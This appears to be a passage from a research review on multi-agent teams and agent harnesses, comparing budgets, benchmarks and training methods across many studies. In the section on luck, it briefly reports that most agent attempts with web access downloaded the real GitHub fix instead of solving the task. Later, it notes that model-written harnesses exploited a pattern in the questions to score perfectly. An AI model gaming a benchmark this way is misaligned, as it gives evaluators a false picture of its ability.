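They also found that using a larger model worked better than building a system around a small one. No system built around Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, even when it used more computation than a single call to the 70B model, which scored 64.3%.

### Many small teams

Wang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from teams on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and completing proofs in Lean. A scoring program could rate every attempt, so choosing the best one was easy. All the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and most worked for 12 hours. The researchers divided 100 agents in three ways.

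- A hundred agents worked alone, and the system kept the best result.
- Ten teams of ten each shared a forum, where agents posted what they had tried and how it scored. The system kept the best team's result.
- On four of the tasks, all hundred agents worked as one team.

The ten teams beat the hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with scores 27% higher on average. On the Lean task, the best separate agent completed 19.0% of the missing proofs and the best team completed 54.8%. Wang and colleagues also tried a single large team on four tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

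They explain this with a simple formula. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ·a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred. On a task about classifying the nodes of a graph, separate agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1.

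Sharing results raised the average enough to outweigh having only a tenth as many attempts. A single team of a hundred gets one attempt, so it can't benefit from variation between attempts, and its members tend to copy one another and settle on one approach. The formula fits less well where many runs fail or scores reach a ceiling, but it correctly predicted which side won on 9 of the 12 tasks.

Scores also leveled off sooner when the agents worked separately. Going from 10 agents to 20 raised scores by 0.64% per extra agent when they worked alone and by 1.27% when they worked in teams. This is partly because 20 agents make 20 separate attempts but only two team attempts, and the second attempt adds more than the twentieth does.

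The budget here was the number of agents multiplied by their hours. Token use was not always equal, because team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone. Splitting the same hours between two agents also helped on the graph task, where one agent averaged 52.7 after 12 hours and two agents sharing a forum averaged 57.4 after six. But the better of two separate agents scored 57.6 after six hours, so with two agents the gain came from a second attempt rather than from sharing.

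### A 27B model against a frontier model

Wang and colleagues then compared the Qwen teams with five GPT-5.6-sol agents at equal cost. Teams of the 27B model scored higher on four of eight tasks. On the Lean task, eight Qwen teams completed 52.0% of the missing proofs, and the best of the five GPT-5.6-sol agents completed 47.9%. GPT-5.6-sol's results varied less from run to run on many of the tasks, so buying more runs added little.

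The score of four out of eight depends on how one prices the open model. Wang and colleagues ran it on their own chips and charged each agent a flat share of the running cost, about $18 on most tasks. At list prices per token, most runs would have cost less, and the 27B model would have matched or beaten GPT-5.6-sol on six of the eight tasks. The GPT-5.6-sol agents also worked alone, so the result shows that a cheap model in teams can match an expensive one without teams, but not what teams of GPT-5.6-sol could do for the same money.

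The 8B Llama model did not match the larger Llama model at any budget tested, probably in part because it had no scoring program to pick out its rare right answers.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Single agents and teams had the same maximum number of working rounds, so a single agent could take more steps than any one team member.

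| Benchmark | Change from a single agent, worst team to best |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a team under an orchestrator. One agent could study regulatory filings while others worked on other parts of the question. In Minecraft, crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. The agents' messages used up rounds that the task needed.

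The kind of team also mattered. The design that did so badly at web browsing had agents work separately, then joined their outputs without comparing them, which is a much weaker procedure than keeping the best of several attempts. The best team for browsing let agents talk to one another directly.

An orchestrator worked well on the financial tasks but badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the shared forum with a manager that assigned all the work, the teams scored lower than even separate agents on the three tasks they reported. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn each other's findings only through the manager. A shared forum probably suits tasks with a scoring program, since each agent can check another agent's claim. The financial tasks have no such program, so a coordinator that compares the analysts' findings is more useful.

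Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. The best team still gained slightly on the office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%, so this threshold is not a fixed limit. With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of how well it divides.

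Their statistical model picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back from fitting, but it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had reported 51% for an earlier version with four benchmarks. They also wrote that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, but that number estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent did.

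### When one context window is too small

Some tasks divide well but produce more material than one agent can read. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4 directs several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents that search in parallel. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed, while the system divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers.

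The two sides did not have matched budgets, and Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using enough tokens. Token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent*. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

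But a single agent might not have been able to use that many tokens. Its search results accumulate in one context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, whereas each subagent has its own. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* links the gain to these separate windows as well as to token use. On such a task, the effects of computation and design can't be fully separated, because the design lets the system use more computation.

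Larger teams also use more computation for communication between agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this for teams of agents building software applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams, while total token use rose with every increase in team size.

### When do more agents beat a stronger one?

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, combine several of these influences in a mathematical model. Agents answer a yes-or-no question in groups of, for example, three. Each group passes its majority vote to the next layer, where the votes are again grouped in threes and decided by majority, and so on. The model tracks the agents' lead over chance, measured as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so an agent that is right 55% of the time has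 a lead of 0.10.

A majority of three independent voters multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. Two things reduce this gain. Messages lose information, which the model represents by a fidelity γ, where γ = 0.9 means that 5% of votes arrive reversed. Agents also make the same mistakes, with correlation ρ. Each layer then multiplies a small lead by

α = γ · [ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)]

If α is 1 or less, adding layers drives the team's accuracy down to chance. If α is above 1, the lead grows until it levels off. This abrupt change is the phase transition in the paper's title.

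A team must also do better than a single agent given the same total computation. In the model, tripling one agent's computation multiplies its lead by 3^β, where β describes how well that agent uses extra computation. Adding a layer triples the number of agents and multiplies the lead by α. Ignoring the overhead of messages, the team is the better use of computation if α > 3^β. Liu and colleagues write this condition as s > β, where s = log α / log 3 for groups of three.

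| Fidelity γ | Correlation ρ | Gain per layer α | A team can win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.26 | β is below 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.08 | β is below 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.98 | never, with many layers |

A reasoning model that makes good use of a longer chain of thought has a high β, which leaves a team less room to improve on it. This fits Tran and Kiela's results at 1,000 tokens. When the single call stops improving, β is close to zero and teams can catch up, as some did at 10,000 tokens.

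Context limits also matter in this model. By the same data-processing argument, a hierarchy of summaries could never do better than a single agent that could read every report. But an agent with a 200,000-token window can read only a hundred 2,000-token reports, so a larger team needs layers of summaries.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations, and nobody has yet measured γ, ρ and β for a real team to see whether the threshold holds. Majority votes on yes-or-no questions are also very different from agents building on one another's partial proofs. The model is most useful for showing what a developer would need to measure before adding agents.

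### Pricing a gain in training compute

All these experiments measure the cost of running a system. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues instead estimated how many times more training computation a model would need to match the improvement from a given technique. They called this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 60% alone and 70% with a search tool. If a version trained with five times as much computation would score 70% alone, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is five. They estimated gains above five for most of the techniques they surveyed.

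The measure puts different kinds of additions, such as a search tool and a voting scheme, on one scale. It also lets a developer compare building a system with training a larger model. But it leaves out the computation used per query, so a prompt that adds almost none can receive the same value as a procedure that calls the model a hundred times. It also has no finite value when a retriever supplies facts newer than the training data, because no amount of training on older data could provide them.

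## Do the gains last when better models arrive?

Some of the gains last. The next model usually beats a system built around the previous one, and in software repair the gap between elaborate and simple harnesses has shrunk to a few points. Larger gaps remain on longer and less familiar tasks, although some of the most striking evidence for these gaps has serious flaws.

A lead can "last" in several senses, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

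- The same system keeps its lead: a system built on this year's model still beats next year's model used alone.
- Systems in general keep a lead: whenever a new model arrives, developers can build a system around it that beats the model alone.
- The lead moves to harder tasks: the new model no longer needs the system for the old tasks, but the system helps it with tasks that were previously out of reach.

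Compound systems rarely stay ahead of newer models for long. o3 beat the full o1-ioi system, and o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on most exams. Researchers test whether systems still improve newer models by running several models on the same tasks, each in both a simple harness and a richer one. They check whether the richer harness's lead shrinks as the models get stronger.

A lead can also shrink just because scores stop at 100%. A harness that prevents half of a model's failures would raise a model that solves 40% of the tasks to 70%, a gain of 30 points, but would raise one that solves 90% only to 95%. The share of failures a harness prevents is therefore worth comparing as well as the gain in points.

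### Software repair

The choice of harness matters much less for software repair than it did two years ago. Guo and colleagues collected published SWE-bench Verified scores for models running in different harnesses. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for each of six models, excluding the vendors' private harnesses.

| Model | Harnesses | Lowest | Highest | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
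| GPT-4o | 3 | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 |

The survey combines the two Opus models in one row, running from 73.2% to 77.6%, but the two scores come from different models. The trend is also less smooth than it looks. Trying more harnesses tends to widen a range, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested in six harnesses, while the Opus models were tested in two each. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in a private harness, which would widen that model's range to about four points.

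*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes closer comparisons by using one baseline throughout, mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model little more than a command line. On the same benchmark, a richer harness called OpenHands added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. The newer model had fewer failures left to prevent, but that explains only part of the drop, because OpenHands also prevented a smaller share of them, 16% compared with 29% for the older model. Another harness's lead fell from 10.4 points to 7.5, although it prevented nearly the same share of failures with both models, 22% for the older and 21% for the newer.

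Hu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with ten models, five each from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a full product that has tools for searching and editing files and can manage long histories. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest.

The DeepSeek models showed a different pattern. OpenCode barely helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle ones more. With the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two harnesses scored almost the same again, at 34.3% and 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex harness, but that an even better model doesn't need one.

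### How much is luck?

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice, with nothing changed, solves a somewhat different set each time. Liu and Han (*What Does a Harness Buy?*, 2026) used this variation as a baseline for judging the effect of switching harnesses or models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had rated as taking at least an hour. At the median, rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

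No harness led on average across the seven models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Liu and Han also tested the older Opus 5 with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its score was within one task of the current version's.

Some pairings of model and harness did differ by more than chance. On a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. A developer therefore can't choose a harness for one model based on results with another.

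Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues used 300, and the narrowing of their Qwen gap from 18 tasks to eight could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the decline in the survey from 20 points to under one, even with the unequal numbers of harnesses.

Liu and Han also kept their agents offline. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub. An agent that can look up the answer needs little help from its harness, so leaks like this could hide a real harness effect in other studies.

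In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion with other tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, with two general-purpose harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, reads the result and acts again in a loop. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

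Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of random redraws of the data, essentially a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5% of redraws. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR lists several reasons why the products might do better in practice. Claude Code and Codex usually have a human user who checks in, but the test had no user, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help. The software connecting the products to the test was also rough, and a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have used Codex better. More tokens probably wouldn't have helped much, since quadrupling the token budget for Opus with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

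Both studies compared one harness with another, and even the simplest let the model open files, run code and respond to errors. They show that elaborate harnesses have little or no general lead over simple ones on these tasks, but not that a model could do without a harness. In programming contests, where a model can compete without a harness, GenCorrect still added about 200 points to a model from 2026, although with a much larger budget. So far, then, systems in general have kept a lead over single models, but the lead often comes from quite basic parts.

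The model also matters more than the harness across a wider range of work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four harnesses on many benchmarks. It estimates that the score gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses.

### Less familiar tasks

Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern on ProgramBench, where an agent gets a working program that it can run and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. This can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, OpenCode did not help weaker models more than mini-SWE-agent did, and only the newest models gained from it consistently. On a third benchmark, GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code to complete varied practical jobs, only models above a certain strength benefited from OpenCode.

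Hu and colleagues tested which parts of a harness helped by adding components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and running the two strongest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| with tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| with task-specific subagents | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| with context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
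| with all components | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The useful subagents had jobs specific to the task, such as studying the original program's behaviour or comparing its output with the new program's. Subagents with general roles, such as architecture design or test generation, lowered the scores of both models. Explicit planning helped a little. Context compression cut the tokens the models read by more than half, but it probably removed requirements and debugging details the models needed later.

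The full set of components also changed how much the agent studied the original program. When the task was to recreate jq, a tool for processing data, the agent in the simple mini-SWE-agent harness ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent made the opposite mistake. It ran the original only three times before writing its own version and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 75% after 45 runs with all the components.

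Extra reading accounts for little of this gain. With all the components, Qwen3.7-Max made more than twice as many tool calls but read only 16% more tokens. Some of the gain may come from a limit of 300 steps per task, which restricts a harness like mini-SWE-agent more because it tends to make only one tool call per step.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.6 points from OpenCode on software repair and 7.3 on ProgramBench. The model still failed about two-thirds of the repair tasks, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the small gain there. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and that developers may have trained models on such tasks. These results are the best evidence that the harness's lead moves to harder tasks, if "harder" means less familiar and more open-ended, not just low-scoring. Liu and Han's 45 tasks were hard by the usual standard, but they were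 repairs, and no harness had a general lead on them.

Guo and colleagues' survey shows a similar contrast. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do varied tasks through a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 76.4% depending on the harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% to 80.2%. Both models are newer than Opus 4.5, whose software repair scores differed by less than a point between the two public harnesses. However, the Terminal-Bench scores come from a public leaderboard, and some teams have presumably tuned their harnesses to the benchmark.

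*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows theoretically that a model may be able to carry out every step of a harness's procedure and still be unable to represent the whole computation itself. Matching the harness may then take a larger model or more reasoning steps. If so, better models should catch up on any fixed task, but the harness should regain its lead on a sufficiently harder one.

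Developers' choices fit this account. An engineer at Anthropic reports that earlier harnesses for web design and long coding jobs raised Claude's performance well above the baseline, but that the gains then levelled off. The next harness used several agents to build complete applications.

### A failed prediction on GAIA

The strongest challenge to the idea that better models need less help comes from an experiment whose author had predicted that they would. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that may require browsing the web, reading files and running code. Starace ran five models in three harnesses:

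- ReAct, here a standard version of the simple loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

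| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Among the Claude models, the gap between the planner-actor-rater harness and ReAct was smaller for more capable models on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted, but not on the harder ones. At Level 2, Opus scored 84% with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct.

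The 28-point gap excludes failed runs, and it shrinks to 14 points if they all count as wrong answers. The experiment completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, and the fault affected Opus mainly in the two planning harnesses. Excluding the failed runs seems fairer because the fault had nothing to do with the harness design, but the remaining questions may not be typical.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a simulated web browser and no text editor, while the two planning harnesses had identical tools, including a search tool that used each company's own search service where one existed. Both planning harnesses helped Opus by similar amounts, so much of Opus's gap could come from better search rather than planning. That might also help explain why the gap varied so much between companies.

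Starace intended to let the models reason before answering but turned this off to save money. A model that can't reason at length presumably gains more from a harness that makes it plan. Hu and colleagues also ran their models without extended reasoning, so both studies may overstate what a harness adds to a current model in normal use.

In Liu and Han's test, turning off reasoning in one Qwen model lowered mini-SWE-agent's score on the 45 hard tasks by 11 points, while Claude Code and OpenCode each gained slightly. This moved mini-SWE-agent from first place to last. The test was small and covered only one model, but it shows how a study without reasoning could find a lead for richer harnesses that would not appear with reasoning on.

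### Weak models

The weakest models may need the most help, but they often don't gain the most from a harness, because they fail to use it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models study records of an agent's attempts and improve its harness, mainly by writing reusable instructions called skills. The table shows six models' scores before these updates and each model's largest gain from them.

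| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before | Gain | SkillsBench, before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | +4.4 | 0.0% | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | +19.3 | 4.7% | +1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.2% | +15.8 | 0.0% | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | +2.4 | 5.8% | +15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | +2.8 | 24.4% | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | +2.6 | 25.6% | +5.8 |

On software repair, mid-strength models gained most. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but often ignored the help. On SkillsBench, a harder set of varied tasks, it opened a skill in only 25% of its attempts and followed its instructions in 14% of those. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.6 were 96% and 76%.

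The gain therefore seems to depend on whether a model can use a harness and still has room to improve. Gains may rise with capability and then fall, which could explain why some studies find that they rise and others that they fall. On the harder benchmark, the largest gain went to a stronger model, Haiku instead of Qwen3-235B, as one would expect if the advantage of a harness shifts to harder tasks as models improve.

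Some harnesses make weak models perform worse. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes one in which the model reviews each of its proposed actions before the system carries it out. When the weakest model in the study reviewed its own actions, it replaced 66% of those it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

A harness designed around the failures of small models can greatly improve their performance. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents one for models that run on a home computer. Such models often stop before producing the requested file, or repeat one failing action until time runs out. The harness checks that the files exist before it lets the model finish, and it blocks repeated actions. With one small Gemma model, it scored 0.821 out of 1 on the developers' own tasks, compared with 0.271 for the best of three other harnesses.

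In a follow-up, one very small model running in a minimal harness called pi tried the same failing directory-listing command 273 times and ended the run without writing anything. The same model completed most of the task in Mingbird, which disabled the repeated call and cleared the history. A strong model would presumably have noticed the error itself, so this kind of help should become less valuable as small models improve.

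A small model with a harness can outperform a larger model without one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses to help GPT-5.4-mini answer four sets of questions about what characters in a story know or believe. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% alone, 76.3% on average with these harnesses and 91.2% with the best one. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% alone.

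Much of this gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. The strong models could study 5% of the questions with their answers, and many of their harnesses contained code that worked out answers by fixed rules. On one set of questions, the best harnesses got perfect scores by using a pattern in the questions. A lead like that could easily remain after the next model arrives, but only on questions that follow the same pattern.

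### When a benchmark is nearly solved

The same experiment shows that a harness can look less useful when the model already scores well without it. Harnesses written by the same set of models added 26 points to GPT-5.4-mini's score and 11 to that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 76% alone. But they prevented similar shares of the two models' failures, 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini.

Wang and Huang ran into this problem in the follow-up, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), which tested five harnesses with four models of up to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird's lead over goose, another harness, fell from 0.52 with the smallest model to 0.26 with the largest. But with the largest model, both harnesses got full marks on six of the 15 tasks, and Mingbird led by 0.44 on the other nine. That figure somewhat overstates the lead, because removing ties increases any average lead.

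The result also depended on which harnesses were compared. Mingbird's lead over the best other harness for each model fell from 0.46 to 0.07, while the gap between the best and worst harness grew from 0.65 to 0.78. Wang and Huang concluded that they could not tell from their data whether harnesses matter more or less as models grow.

*Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 tasks, had a similar problem, because its result depended on the score at which a task counted as solved. At a threshold of 0.8, stronger models were much less sensitive to the choice of harness (correlation −0.73). When only a perfect score counted, model strength and sensitivity to the harness were almost unrelated (+0.16).

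Even Liu and Han's careful experiment left little room for a measurable lead with the strongest model, because Opus 5.5 already solved 93.1% of 391 of the easier tasks with mini-SWE-agent. It solved 95.1% with Claude Code, and the two-point difference could be chance. If the difference is real, Claude Code prevented 29% of the failures that remained with mini-SWE-agent. OpenHands prevented the same share with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when its lead was 13.6 points.

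## Which parts of a system can training absorb into the model?

Training can absorb much of the procedure that a harness imposes, such as planning, reviewing a draft or deciding when to search. It can also absorb searches over many attempts, but only if the model is large enough or can reason for long enough. It can't absorb what the harness connects the model to, such as documents written after training or the result of running a program.

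A developer can train a procedure into the weights in two ways. One is to run a model in the harness on many tasks, keep the traces (records of what the model wrote and did) from successful attempts, and train a model to reproduce them. The other is reinforcement learning with the tools attached, where the model controls when they are used and the reward depends on the result. In the meeting-room example, the harness always ran the sample case. After either kind of training, a model might trigger that run unprompted, but a code executor would still have to perform it.

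### Learning when to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small Qwen models to search. The model could interrupt its reasoning to write a query, and the harness would insert three passages from Wikipedia. The model then resumed reasoning and could search again. It earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. The weight updates used only the tokens the model had written, so training did not push it to memorise the passages.

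The table gives average scores on seven question sets for the 7B model, starting from the same instruction-tuned version each time.

| Setup | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No search | 18.1% |
| One search before answering | 30.4% |
| Prompted to search while reasoning | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 38.5% |

Before training, the model did worse when it managed its own searches than when the system ran one fixed search, but after training it did eight points better. Most of that gain came on questions that combine several facts. On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, the trained model beat the fixed search by only half a point.

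Jin and colleagues got a higher score, 43.1%, by starting from a version without instruction tuning. The score fell to 34.3% when they included the retrieved passages in computing the weight updates. In both cases the model learned a search strategy but still relied on Wikipedia for the facts.

### Distilling a team

In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to do the work of a multi-agent system. They converted logs of multi-agent systems into traces for a single model, fine-tuned the model on them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting model switches between roles and tools within one run, and it set new records on web and programming benchmarks.

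In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained single models on reasoning traces from debates. In each debate, five copies of one model answered a question, read one another's reasoning and revised their own. The researchers favoured traces in which a copy corrected its own mistake after criticism. Training on these traces improved the single models by 4.8% on average, slightly less than running the debate itself did.

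The average gain was 4–6% on the kind of question used in training and 1–3% on others. It was smallest on medical exam questions, which depend heavily on facts. In the main tests, the debaters were 32B models and the students had at most 8B parameters, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model rather than a team.

### Models that run their own subagents

Sakana AI's Fugu learned to direct other companies' models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a model to create and direct its own subagents. The subagents ran on frozen earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learned. Training both would have made it hard to tell whether a failure came from the plan or from a subagent's work.

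Early in training, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. Moonshot AI added a reward for creating subagents, but this encouraged the orchestrator to create many unnecessary ones. The company discouraged this by also rewarding subtasks that the subagents finished. Both extra rewards shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

The training also limited "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that need 5, 8 and 12 steps, the total is 26 steps but only 13 are critical. On wide searches, the trained system scored 79.0% for the completeness and accuracy of its lists, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. The critical-step limit controls time but not total computation, so the two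 systems were not compared at equal computation.

The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that K2.5 could use up to 100 subagents and its successor K2.6 up to 300. The full training method is not public, so other groups can't easily reproduce the result.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained every level of the hierarchy at once. An agent can start copies of itself, which can start further copies, all with the same weights. Each agent's reward is

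own success + λ × (average success of its direct subagents)

With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task while two of its three subagents succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. Because the reward uses the subagents' average success, an agent can't raise its reward just by creating more subagents. The researchers trained a 4B model on crafting tasks with four to six levels of ingredients and tested it on tasks with up to nine. The model handled the harder tasks by delegating up to ten levels deep.

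An agent that creates its own subtasks has no reference answers to check its work against. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes training one model to split up tasks, solve the parts and write the criteria for judging them. The trained model beat strong recursive agents by 5.4 and 13.1 points on two sets of text-based tasks. Using the learned criteria to guide a search over several attempts added another 2.4 points on the second set, so search outside the model still helped after it had learned to judge its own work.

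### Removing the harness after training

The most direct test is to train a model with a harness and then remove the harness. *Harness-Zero* built a specialised harness for each of three kinds of task. GPT-5.6 Sol, guided by the rules of the task's harness, reviewed every action that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, proposed. It let sound actions through and rewrote the others as commands the small model could have issued itself. *Harness-Zero* then trained the small model on the corrected traces and tested it with only a command line.

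| Task | Original model, command line | Original model, special harness | Trained model, command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Planning chemical reactions | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model recovered the benefit of the harness on average, and it read 27% to 87% fewer tokens because it no longer needed the harness's long instructions. The researchers concluded that procedures are easier to absorb than specialist knowledge, since the trained model fell behind only in chemistry. That is plausible, but each test had only 56 to 100 items, so the gaps between the last two columns could be due to chance. The improvement over the original model is much clearer.

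The type of training data mattered a great deal. On the chemistry tasks, training the small model to copy GPT-5.6 Sol's own traces left it at 12%. Training it to copy traces that GPT-5.6 Sol produced inside the special harness lowered it to 3%, because it kept calling tools it no longer had. Corrections based on the right answers raised it only to 15%. The method that reached 30% started from the small model's own attempts and corrected them using general rules, which probably taught it to recover from its own mistakes.

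Once a model has absorbed a procedure, the original harness can hinder the model. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a test on choosing criminal charges, in which the trained model had learned to recall several possible charges and compare them. When the researchers put the old harness back, it supplied similar past cases that clustered around an obvious but wrong charge.

### The Bitter Lesson

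These results bear on an older argument about hand-built structure. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that used more computation overtook these programs. In speech recognition, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

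If the pattern holds for compound systems, better-trained models should outperform fixed roles and hand-written strategies. o3's replacement of o1-ioi's contest strategy fits this prediction, as does a trained orchestrator that learns on its own when to divide a task.

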